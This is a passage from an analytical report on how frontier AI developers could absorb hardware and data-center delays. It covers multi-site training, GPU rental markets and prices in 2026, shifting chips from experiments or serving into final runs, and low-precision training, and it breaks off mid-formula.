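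DiLoCo could help at short notice if the developer already has suitable buildings but only ordinary connections between them. According to Douillard, existing internet connections between data centers can provide the 2–5 Gbps that the 12-billion-parameter run needed. The developer would still need to have tested the software beforehand, because using several sites complicates checkpoints, scheduling and recovery from failures, and it would be a bad idea to try a new training method in the middle of a delayed frontier run.

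More connections also mean more failures. If each of the 23 links in Epoch's design broke once a year and took 12 hours to repair, and the run stopped every time, it would lose about three days out of every 100, almost as much as it loses to synchronization. A run across two campuses joined by one link would lose only a few hours in the same period. Spare routes would reduce the loss, as would a method like Decoupled DiLoCo that lets the other sites keep training.

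Epoch expects developers to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power. A single campus is simpler to run and can handle any training method, including future ones that need far more communication. Crusoe, a data center company, says its 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts. Epoch thinks developers will build single sites up to about a gigawatt and use networks of sites for clusters over 10 gigawatts, when no utility can supply enough power in one place.

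This preference makes developers more vulnerable to a late site. In the 23-site design, one average site arriving late would set the developer back only 0.3 months, because the other 22 could start without it. A late campus meant to supply half of the chips sets the developer back many times longer.

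## Renting capacity

A developer facing delays to its chips or data center can rent a cluster that is already running in someone else's building. The provider supplies the chips, power and network together, so renting works for both kinds of delay. The largest providers are cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, known as hyperscalers. Smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius, known as neoclouds, mostly rent out AI chips. Providers usually charge per GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour.

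### From one hour to several years

The fastest way to rent is on demand. If a provider has unused chips, a customer can start using them within minutes and stop at any time, but the provider doesn't promise to have any. A reservation gives the customer a fixed number of chips for a fixed period. In late 2023, Amazon began offering short reservations to customers who needed chips for a single job, as Knight reports in *Nvidia AI GPU buyers are selling surplus hardware as supply constraints ease*. At first, one reservation covered at most 512 GPUs for two weeks, while training Llama 3 took 32 times as many GPUs for about three months.

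Larger customers sign contracts for several years. These contracts can cover an existing cluster, chips the provider has ordered, or a data center it has not yet built. In the last case, the developer has to wait for construction, just as it would for its own site. Only existing capacity can make up for a delay of a few months, and most of it is already rented.

### Why a training run needs one block

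The chips in an ordinary training run synchronize at every step, so a developer can't replace a cluster of 50,000 GPUs with 50,000 GPUs scattered across a hundred data centers, even if the total rent is the same.

Large and small blocks of GPUs have become almost separate rental markets. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out part of its AI computing capacity, puts the dividing line at about 5,000 GPUs. In November 2026, he said that rents were rising for large, intact clusters with fast training networks and falling for smaller ones, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026). Musk has an interest in saying this because SpaceX is trying to rent out large clusters.

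Some developers do rent on that scale. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* describes a deal in which the Chinese company Tencent leases 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia from Oracle. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, discussed renting clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwell GPUs in Europe, but to run finished models. That doesn't require all the chips to work on one task.

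Small clusters can still help with part of a training run, such as generating attempts at tasks for reinforcement learning. A developer could also connect them with DiLoCo for pre-training, but replacing 50,000 chips would take ten clusters of 5,000, and model quality falls as the number of clusters grows.

### Waiting, then renting more chips

*The longest training run* assumes that a developer buys its chips. Sevilla and colleagues expect a developer who rents to instead wait as long as possible and then train briefly on many more chips.

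A renter pays for chip-hours. With a budget M and a rent of r per chip-hour, the developer can afford any number of chips N and run length L that satisfy

N × L = M/r

A developer that rents chips pays about the same to use three times as many for a third as long. A developer that buys chips can't make this trade, because it pays the full price of each chip however briefly it uses it. If rents fall over time, a renter gets the most compute for its budget by renting just before its deadline.

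Suppose a developer compresses a three-month training run into the last month before its deadline. It then uses its chip-hours one month later on average. If rents fall as fast as hardware price-performance improves (1.35x a year), the same budget buys about 2.5% more chip-hours. The developer gains more from being able to use newer algorithms, since it starts two months later. If algorithms improve by 3x a year, this raises effective compute by 20%.

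Sevilla and colleagues limit the argument to runs that need a small share of the available capacity. A run that takes 90 days on 50,000 GPUs would need 150,000 to finish in 30 days and 450,000 to finish in ten, which is close to Omdia's estimate of how many Hopper chips Microsoft bought in 2024. No provider is likely to keep that many chips free for last-minute customers. A provider that could rent them out for only one month in three would have to charge three times as much per hour to earn the same revenue. The developer would also have to use larger batches, which waste compute beyond the critical batch size.

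Providers therefore usually want a commitment of several years for a large block of chips. The developer then pays for the chips whether or not it uses them. This puts it in much the same position as an owner, so the usual limit on run length applies again.

Waiting can also backfire because rents sometimes rise. The price of an H100-hour rose 22% between early August and early September 2026. A developer with a fixed budget who waited that month could afford 18% fewer chip-hours, a loss equal to 1.5 months of trend growth.

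### What the large developers have rented

Most of the capacity in the biggest contracts of late 2025 was due later. OpenAI said in November that it would start using Amazon's chips immediately under a $38 billion, seven-year agreement, but the companies aimed to have all the capacity in place only by the end of 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million Google TPUs, with well over a gigawatt coming online in 2026. In September, CoreWeave disclosed that Meta had committed to pay it up to about $14.2 billion through 2031. These contracts help a developer keep its compute growing, but only capacity that is ready at the start can cover a sudden delay.

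Anthropic and Google also rent from SpaceX, a direct competitor that built its data centers partly to train its own Grok models. According to IT之家, Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month under a contract that runs to June 2029. Anthropic is due to pay $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, once SpaceX has delivered all the agreed capacity. At $10 to $12 per GPU-hour, roughly SpaceX's price for large customers in November 2026, $3.1 billion would cover between 350,000 and 425,000 Blackwells. The actual mix differs because Anthropic also rents about 50,000 older H200s.

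After an initial period, Anthropic and Google can cancel their rental contracts with 90 days' notice, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*. Anthropic could therefore rent only until its own capacity was ready, although the notice period would still cost it about $9 billion at the full monthly rate.

It is unclear whether Anthropic will keep renting. An Anthropic executive told analysts that the agreement wouldn't continue past mid-2027. Musk replied that Anthropic's leaders had told him they would very probably keep renting and wanted another 10 gigawatts. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) cites a note by SemiAnalysis, according to which Anthropic might give up the 50,000 H200s, though neither company had confirmed this. SpaceX was already offering the chips to other customers from early 2027.

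At 30% utilization, 50,000 H200s would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, a third of Grok 3's training compute. If frontier training compute has grown by 5x a year since Grok 4, the largest models of mid-2027 will need roughly 100 times what this cluster could perform in 90 days. The cluster, although ten times the size of Musk's dividing line, would then add only about 1% to the training run for such a model.

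Renting 50,000 Blackwells for 90 days would also be expensive, at $1.1 to $1.3 billion if each chip rents for $10 to $12 an hour. Buying them would cost at least $1.25 billion at the price implied by Google's reported order, though the rent also pays for the building, power and network. A developer that only needs to cover one delayed run may still prefer to rent because it has nowhere to put its own chips.

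### When the provider is late

Providers have construction delays too. In November 2025, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion because an outside company building one of its data centers had fallen behind. CoreWeave told investors that the affected customer had accepted a later delivery date and that the contract kept its full value. The Wall Street Journal later reported that a delayed CoreWeave site in Denton, Texas, was meant for OpenAI.

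CoreWeave's revenue forecast fell by only about 3%, but that doesn't measure how much training time its customer lost. If a rented site was due to supply a quarter of a run's chips and stayed closed throughout the run, the customer would fall 2.1 months behind the trend. If the site opened three months late and the customer extended the run, training would take about three weeks longer.

A developer that rents from a company like CoreWeave may depend on a landlord and a builder it has no contract with. Renting from several providers reduces the damage from one late building but doesn't protect against a late chip generation, because all the providers wait for the same chips.

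### Rents as a gauge of slack

Rental prices roughly indicate how many chips are available. Rents for older chips normally fall when a new generation arrives, so a rise suggests that customers can't get as many of the new chips as they want. In September 2026, rent for the four-year-old H100 was rising. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported a price of $3.28 an hour from Ornn, which runs a marketplace for computing power and tracks rents.

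| Measure | Date in 2026 | Chip | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornn | 7 September | H100 | 3.28 |
| Ornn | 7 September | H200 | 4.56 |
| Ornn | 7 September | B200 | 6.75 |
| Completed rentals at neoclouds | 16 October | H100 | 2.74 |
| Median advertised price | 12–18 October | H100 | 3.53 |
| Liquid Compute | 24 November | B300 | 7.19 |
| SpaceX offers for small clusters | Late November | B200 and B300 | 10–12 |

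The H200 cost 39% more than the H100, although their peak training speeds are the same. Customers were probably paying for the H200's larger and faster memory, which helps most when running finished models. A developer can therefore get more training compute per dollar from H100s, if it can find enough of them in one place.

iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) puts the rise in GPU rents since January at 143% for the H200, 111% for the B200 and 54% for the H100, based on Ornn data published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. At the higher rent, a fixed budget would buy 41% as many H200-hours as in January, a loss equal to 6.6 months of trend growth. Before rising, H100 and B200 rents had fallen to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter.

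Asianet Newsable cites the same source but reports different increases, 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100. It also says that rents were 9% to 143% higher than they would have been if the chips had lost value evenly over six years. Those are iXBT's lowest and highest figures, so iXBT may have mistaken a comparison with depreciation for a change since January. But that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the H200's rise should be more than 160% when measured against a January price that falls with depreciation, and iXBT's figure is lower. In both accounts, H200 and B200 rents more than doubled.

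Measures of the current rent differ as well. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals at neoclouds averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median price across 36 advertised listings was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The average gives more weight to large rentals, which are often discounted. The date of measurement also matters, since Ornn's H100 price moved between the mid-$2 range and more than $3 within 30 days.

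Price changes also differ by type of provider. Citing the Financial Times, TrendForce reported that B200 rents fell from $3.20 to $2.80 during 2025, while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle left their prices largely unchanged. An index that mostly covers neoclouds can therefore move a lot while the largest providers' prices stay the same. These indices are also a poor guide to the private, multi-year contracts through which developers get most of their capacity.

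### What changed in November 2026

In early November, capacity still seemed scarce. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* described companies that normally lease from cloud providers but were finding it harder to get enough capacity. By the end of the month, the outlet's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported "a sudden overhang of supply."

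NOWnews repeats most of that article's evidence. An unnamed executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30–40% within weeks. Eugene Cheah, chief executive of Featherless AI, had just agreed to leases of three to five years for two kinds of Blackwell chip at up to 20% below the average October price. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 fell by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. At an event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants were sellers and 23% were buyers, although people with unwanted contracts had the most reason to attend.

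New US export rules were one cause. According to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*, data centers in countries including Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil now need a US license to buy advanced American chips if they provide substantial computing capacity to Chinese customers. The rules took effect on 19 November, and sellers began looking for other buyers for thousands of B300 chips.

Ronit Jain, who runs the price tracker Liquid Compute, said that Asian data centers were trying to sell their spare capacity to American customers. His index for the B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. But he said the price had already started to fall in October, so the rule can't be the only cause.

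Some AI startups had also rented more capacity than they needed and were quietly trying to pass it on, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. In 世界新聞網's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, one broker said he had expected developers to rent out their clusters between training runs. A developer whose data center was late could rent a cluster during such a gap if the timing suited, but the owner would want the chips back for its next run.

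In the same month, SpaceX lowered its offers for small, short-term Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 to $10–12 an hour. New Street Research, an investment research firm, didn't consider this a collapse, because small customers would now pay about the same as Anthropic and Google. The H200 offer is harder to fit with Musk's claim that large clusters were getting more expensive. SpaceX was asking about $5 an hour for the block of 50,000 H200s, 23% less than the going rate that week, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%*. Some of that discount may be for committing months in advance to older-generation chips.

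The reversal was probably smaller than headlines suggested. In early December, TechCrunch found that three rental price indices had remained fairly stable, 世界新聞網 reported, though these again mostly covered neoclouds. According to Liquid Compute, a B300 still cost 58% more to rent than a year earlier. The report of the largest drop came from one unnamed executive. The 8.8% fall in B200 rents would let a developer with a fixed budget rent extra compute equal to only 0.7 months of trend growth.

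Something similar happened in early 2024, when some H100 owners resold their chips and rented instead. Nvidia's chip sales kept growing through that year, so a few weeks of surplus are weak evidence that capacity will stay easy to find.

### Providers need loans

Neoclouds borrow heavily to buy chips, so lenders affect how much capacity developers can rent a year or two later. As of October 2026, banks were becoming more willing to lend for chips in Asia. Banks had played key roles in about $3.8 billion of recent loans to three providers, according to Chuang and Liu's *Banks chase risky chip loans*.

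Borrowing soon became harder for the weaker companies. Bonds that CoreWeave had issued in June at a 9.625% yield were yielding nearly 15% in mid-November, according to CNA's *Nvidia turmoil marks the end of easy money for the AI trade*. After Nvidia suddenly changed its chief executive, a decision its board later reversed, investors also doubted whether it would keep supporting neoclouds as generously. Nebius had already failed to sell high-yield bonds in September and took a $3.5 billion secured loan instead, according to SGGP's *Ngân hàng dè dặt với các khoản vay*.

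Credit also seems to be tightening more widely. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back* reports that sales of securities backed by American data centers were 19.9% lower in the three months to early November than a year earlier. The Dutch bank ING was trying to sell about $500 million of its data center loans. These figures cover the cost and amount of borrowing, so they don't establish whether lenders now finance a smaller share of each chip purchase.

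Higher interest rates alone wouldn't raise rents much. If a provider borrowed $1.25 billion for 50,000 Blackwell GPUs, raising the interest rate from 9.625% to 15% would cost it another $67 million a year, or 15 cents per GPU-hour. The greater risk is that a provider can't borrow at all and never orders the chips.

The hyperscalers are less exposed because they pay for much of their construction from their own income and had issued $296 billion in bonds in 2026. A contract with a large developer can also help a neocloud borrow. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), a personal newsletter that cites Bloomberg, reports that banks were preparing a $4.5 billion loan to CoreWeave tied to its contract with Meta. Such a contract can add capacity only after the provider has bought and installed the chips.

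### One developer's slack and the industry's

Until then, renting mostly moves existing chips from one company to another. Suppose developers A and B each plan a training run on 100,000 chips of the same type. Each has 50,000 and expects the other 50,000 before the run. Cloud providers have another 50,000 that either developer can rent.

| Situation | Chips for A | A's loss in months | Chips for B | B's loss in months |
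|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A's new chips are late, and A rents all 50,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Both deliveries are late, and A and B share the rented chips | 75,000 | 2.1 | 75,000 | 2.1 |
| Both deliveries are late, and A rents all 50,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 5.2 |

If only A's chips are late, renting makes up for the whole delay. If both deliveries are late, the two developers have 150,000 chips between them instead of 200,000, however they divide the rented ones. A can still get all of its planned compute by outbidding B, but B then loses half of its own. Their bidding raises the rent without adding any chips in time for the runs.

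The example also leaves out the providers' other customers. If the 50,000 chips were idle, renting them adds to the total used for training. If smaller companies were using them, those companies lose access when their contracts end. The same applies when the provider is a rival. For example, chips that SpaceX rents to Anthropic are not available for training Grok.

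## Moving chips already in use into the training run

A developer that can't buy or rent enough chips can add compute to its final training run by moving chips from its other work. The final run, which produces the released model, uses only part of the developer's chips. The others run experiments, generate training data, train models that are never released, and answer customers' requests (called serving, or inference).

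### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving customers. The final training runs of its released models cost about $500 million, a tenth of the R&D total. Most of the rest went to experiments and other research.

The spending totals come from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter of that year. OpenAI listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and counted $2 billion. If the cost was spread over four years, total R&D spending was $7 billion and the final runs' share was 7%.

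Epoch had to estimate the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Mid-range values give roughly $400 million, so the total for final runs depends heavily on this one model. Even if GPT-4.5 had cost twice that, final runs would have made up less than a fifth of R&D spending.

Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed their R&D compute spending before they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 12.3% of that spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure is less certain because a single video model accounts for about 40% of the estimated training cost. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because chips sit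 idle more often during experiments.

Newer figures separate serving from R&D, but not final training runs from experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving and R&D in 2025. For Anthropic, the best source is its IPO prospectus, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses to estimate limits on the share of compute going to each.

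| Developer and period | Serving customers | R&D | Final runs as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 26% | 74% | 10% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | Unknown |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At most 44% | At least 51% | Unknown |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27% | At least 66% | Unknown |

Anthropic's R&D share includes its staff's use of Claude, and the remainder is free public access. OpenAI's accounts are consistent with a growing share of compute going to customers. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's cost of revenue, which includes serving its models, rose 2.8-fold from 2024 to 2025, while its R&D spending rose 2.5-fold. But R&D spending includes salaries as well as compute, so the accounts aren't enough to confirm an even split.

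### Doubling the final run's share

Suppose a developer has a million H100s and uses 100,000 for a 90-day final training run, 300,000 to serve customers, and 600,000 for experiments and other R&D. At 40% utilization, the final run uses 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer moves another 100,000 chips into the run, the run's share of the fleet rises from 10% to 20% and its compute doubles. At the trend rate of growth, that increase would take 5.2 months.

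If all 100,000 chips come from other R&D, that work loses a sixth of its chips for three months. Serving would lose a third of its chips if they all came from there instead. The developer also can't repeat the move for long, because a final run that starts at 10% of the fleet reaches 80% after three doublings.

A tenth is a realistic average over a year, but a run can use a much larger share of the fleet while it lasts. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later. The fleet was probably equivalent to around 200,000 in mid-2024, when Epoch thinks OpenAI was training GPT-4.5. A cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 would have been 20–50% of the fleet. At 50%, doubling the run's share would have taken every chip OpenAI was using for other work.

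Companies also differ in how much room they have to move chips. The table below shows the share of each company's fleet needed for a 90-day run with Grok 4's training compute (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP), and for a run five times larger. It uses Epoch's central estimates of fleet size and assumes 40% utilization.

| Developer | Fleet in December 2025, in H100 equivalents | Run of Grok 4's size | Run five times larger |
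|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 9% | 47% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 10% | 51% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 14% | 68% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% | 82% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 26% | 132% |

Epoch's estimate of Google DeepMind's fleet ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million because Epoch doesn't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other products.

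In practice, a developer can't move all its chips into the training run. Many are in other buildings, so adding them means training across several sites. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and combining these in one run would be difficult. The easiest chips to move are those already running experiments in the same data center as the final run.

### What the experiments lose

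Experiments help developers find better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given result. The loss from cutting experiments looks small in a rough calculation. If algorithms improve by 3x a year, at a pace proportional to the compute spent on experiments, cutting that compute by a sixth for three months would leave the developer with algorithms about 5% less efficient than planned. That is a loss of a third of a month, compared with a gain of 5.2 months for the final run.

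If the trade were that good, developers would probably already give their final runs a much larger share of their compute. The calculation leaves out several drawbacks. Some experiments are needed to prepare for the final run, and a developer that skips them risks wasting months of compute on a flawed design. Others only work at large scale, so losing a sixth of the chips may rule them out. Running fewer experiments also leaves every later model with less efficient algorithms, while the extra compute benefits only one model.

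Grok 4 may be an example of a large run with too little research behind it. Transformer reports that xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, but that observers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other developers had made. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University said xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". This is only one example, but the suspicion is consistent with how other developers divide their compute.

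The amount of compute taken from other work grows quickly with the size of the run. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months in early 2025, which he called "pretty irresponsible". By one estimate, 44% of compute went to customers, which would have left only about 6% for experiments. He assumed a fleet of about 500,000 GPUs. With Epoch's newer estimate of 386,000 H100 equivalents and 40% utilization, the run would have needed 84% of the fleet if OpenAI had trained in 16-bit arithmetic.

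### What the customers lose

Moving chips from serving customers to training became much more expensive between 2025 and 2026. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic earned $1.14 for every dollar it spent on serving. A year later, it earned $6.84. Moving a tenth of its compute from serving to training in the first half of 2026 would have cut its serving capacity by at least 38% and, at the average rate, its revenue by about $6.1 billion over the six months.

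The actual loss would be smaller, because a company can cut its least valuable services first. Free access to Claude used at most 7% of Anthropic's compute, so ending it could have supplied up to 70% of the chips in this example. But free users sometimes become paying customers, and they might go to a competitor if free access ended.

Anthropic had little spare capacity. It says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute." In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was almost 15 times as high as a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs were only four times as high, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Other developers may have faced similar pressure. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated in May that demand for tokens was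 growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

A developer can rent chips to replace those it takes from customers, but short-term capacity is expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is more than its average quarterly spending on all compute in the first half of the year. Anthropic said this capacity cost "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts and named it as a main reason for the quarter's operating loss. The drop in rents in November may have made renting replacements cheaper.

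### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Developers also change the share of their compute that goes to the final training run for reasons largely unrelated to late hardware. OpenAI's fleet grew more than fourfold in 2025, but GPT-5, released that August, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this mainly to new post-training methods.

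Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then they found ways to train models to reason through problems, which made extra post-training far more valuable. Epoch estimates that developers using these methods could match earlier performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its simplified example, a developer could match a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

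OpenAI could in principle have used the new methods on GPT-4.5 and got an even better model, but Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments. Post-training needs a lot of testing, and each test takes longer and costs more with a larger model. Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and many people had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model was also cheaper to serve, although Epoch isn't sure how much that mattered.

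OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, if experiments are included. Its spending on R&D compute was due to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had enough compute for a bigger final run but seems to have had better uses for it.

This is Epoch's interpretation of OpenAI's motives, while Transformer puts more weight on a shortage of GPUs. Both explanations can be true, because a developer with several good uses for its chips will always be short of them. New hardware makes the choice easier, but the developer still has to decide how much compute to give the final training run. Epoch estimates that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Growth of 5x a year would have multiplied training compute by 56 over that period.

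The savings from the new methods were also temporary. By one estimate Epoch cites, developers could increase the compute used for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute catches up in eight months, and further growth then takes as much compute as growth in pre-training.

### Higher utilization

A developer can also get more compute from the chips already in the run by keeping them busier. It can send data while the chips are still calculating, divide the model among them more evenly, or recover faster from failures. Raising utilization from 40% to 50%, for example, adds as much compute as 1.7 months of trend growth.

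Developers have improved utilization slowly. At Epoch AI's rate of 1.1x a year, a year of improvement equals only 0.7 months of growth in training compute. Epoch calculates that utilization would account for about 7% of that growth, with an interval from 0% to 12%.

Reinforcement learning may even push the average down, because generating attempts at tasks uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilization for pre-training at the Chinese developers and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. An appendix to their article uses 1–10% for reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of the first two ranges, a run that moves half its chip time from pre-training to reinforcement learning loses a quarter of its FLOP, or 2.1 months. Such a run also has more room to improve its utilization.

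Each improvement helps only once. A developer whose chips are already busy 50% of the time starts its next run from that level and can never exceed 100%.

### Lower-precision arithmetic

Chips calculate faster when they store each number with fewer bits, because shorter numbers require simpler circuits and less memory traffic. On an H100, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the peak speed. Developers have trained most large models mainly in 16-bit formats, but they are moving to an 8-bit format called FP8 and have begun to test 4-bit formats, or FP4.

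The whole run doesn't become twice as fast, because some calculations need more precision and the chips still spend time waiting for data. If the faster format applies to a share p of the original training time and makes that part k times as fast, the overall speedup is

1/(1 − p + p/k)

In 2024, engineers at IBM and Meta reported that 8-bit training of Llama models on H100s was up to 1.5 times as fast as 16-bit training. If 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of the part of training it applies to (k = 2), a 1.5x overall speedup means that part took two-thirds of the 16-bit training time (p = 2/3). This speedup equals 3.0 months of trend growth. If 4-bit arithmetic doubled the speed of the same part again, the overall speedup would rise from 1.5x to 2x, adding only 2.1 months.

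Fewer bits also mean larger rounding errors, which can make the model worse. Developers limit the damage by scaling small groups of numbers to fit the format and keeping the most sensitive parts of the calculation at higher precision. In tests DeepSeek ran before training DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit training changed the loss by less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit training, which is small enough to be random variation.

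The losses with 4-bit training are larger. Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in 2025 and found that its loss was up to about 1.5% higher than with 8-bit training, although its scores on a test of general knowledge were almost the same. By the exchange rate between loss and compute in the DiLoCo experiments, a 1.5% higher loss is equivalent to a delay of about 2.5 months, slightly more than the 2.1 months gained from the extra speed. That rate comes from much smaller training runs, so 4-bit training may still be worthwhile, but its benefit is clearly smaller than the rise in FLOP suggests.

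A developer can switch from 16 to 8 bits only once, and the switch gains it nothing if its plan already assumed 8-bit training. The older chips also have to support the format. Hoppers have no hardware to speed up 4-bit training, and Nvidia's older A100 has none for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

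## How much delay the margins absorb together

A developer with late hardware can use several margins at once. The table below estimates the slack in each, assuming a planned run of three months and trend growth of 5x a year. The figures for older chips come from the Phoenix comparison of Hoppers and Blackwells. The figures for using several sites assume that the late data center was meant to hold half of the run's chips.

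| Margin | Delay it can cover | How soon it works | Slack (estimates) | What exhausts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer run | Late chips or late site | At once for a later finish; an earlier start takes months of notice | 2.9x (8 months) with an earlier start; 2.3 months net with a later finish | The nine-month limit and rivals' releases |
| Older chips | Late chips | After installation if in stock; three to nine months longer on a new order | 1.3x (2.0 months) with power fixed; 2.5x (6.9 months) with ample power and space | Power, floor space and the end of production |
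| Several sites | Late site | After installation if buildings and network exist; otherwise years | 1.4x (2.6 months) with room for half of the displaced chips; 1.9x (4.8 months) with room for all | Spare power in other buildings |
| Renting | Late chips or late site | Minutes for a few chips; months or years for a large block | 1x to 2x (0 to 5.2 months) for one developer; close to 1x for all developers together | Large clusters that nobody else is using |
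| Moving chips from other work | Late chips or late site | Days or weeks within one data center | 1.25x to 2x (1.7 to 5.2 months) | Experiments and customers that need the chips |

The range for moving chips is a judgment about how much other work a developer will give up. In a study of how far training could grow by 2030, Epoch AI assumed that a company might put up to 80% of its capacity into one large run, leaving a fifth for experiments and customers. The table leaves out higher utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which could add 1.7 and 3.0 months respectively, but only for a developer that hadn't already planned to use them.

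Multiplying the largest figure in each row gives about 55x, or 30 months of trend growth. No developer could get close to that, because the margins compete for the same power, chips and time.

### Why the multiples can't simply be multiplied

Older chips need more power for the same computing speed, so they are a poor way to make up for a late site. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), assumes that AI hardware becomes 33–52% more energy-efficient each year. Chips two years older would then need 1.8 to 2.3 times as much power for the same speed, and the Hoppers in the Phoenix example need 1.9 times as much. When a site is late, the developer already has the newer chips but is short of places to run them. Using its remaining power for older chips instead would slow the run.

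Splitting a run over several sites adds no chips, so it helps when chips are late only if the developer has bought extra older ones that don't fit in its main building. The developer can also use the spare power at another site only once, so with 40 megawatts it can run about 24,000 Blackwells or 31,000 Hoppers, but not both.

Renting chips and moving them from experiments to the final run also overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI, so most of the chips they could move are already rented. A newly rented cluster can join the final run or replace chips taken from experiments, but counting it under both margins would count the same chips twice.

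If a developer borrows chips from experiments, a longer run also keeps those chips away for longer. Suppose a developer adds 25,000 borrowed chips to a run on 100,000. Over three months, the experiments lose 75,000 chip-months. If the developer also extends the run to 7.5 months, the experiments lose about 188,000.

The slack in run length shrinks every year even if no hardware is late. If runs lengthen by 1.4x a year, a three-month run becomes 4.2 months next year, then 5.9 and 8.2 months. The room below the 8.6-month limit falls from 2.9x to 2.0x, 1.5x and finally 1.05x. A developer that goes straight to 8.6 months gets all of this growth at once, but its later runs can't get any longer. Its training compute then grows by only 3.6x a year, and after about three years it has roughly the same compute as if it had lengthened its runs gradually.

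EPRI already assumes that run length will grow more slowly, at 10–20% a year, partly because runs now last more than 100 days. If run length grew by 15% a year instead of 40%, and everything else stayed the same, training compute would grow by 4.1x a year. Epoch AI suggests that developers could compensate by building clusters faster or spreading runs over more clusters. Both would make growth in training compute depend more on sites being ready on time.

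### Assumptions for three delays

How much these overlaps matter depends on the delay. The three scenarios below concern developers that had planned a run exactly on trend, and they share four assumptions:

- The planned run lasts three months, and the developer learns of the delay too late to start earlier.
- The developer moves chips from experiments on the same campus into the run and makes it 1.25 times as fast.
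- If the run is still behind the trend, the developer finishes it later, for as long as an extra month adds more compute than the trend does.
- The developer rents no extra chips, and utilization and number formats stay as planned.

A delay is covered if the finished model has as much compute as the trend calls for on the day training ends, even when that day is later than planned. Let s be the share of the planned computing speed that the developer can still get, L₀ the planned run length, L the actual one, and G the trend's annual growth. The number of months left uncovered is

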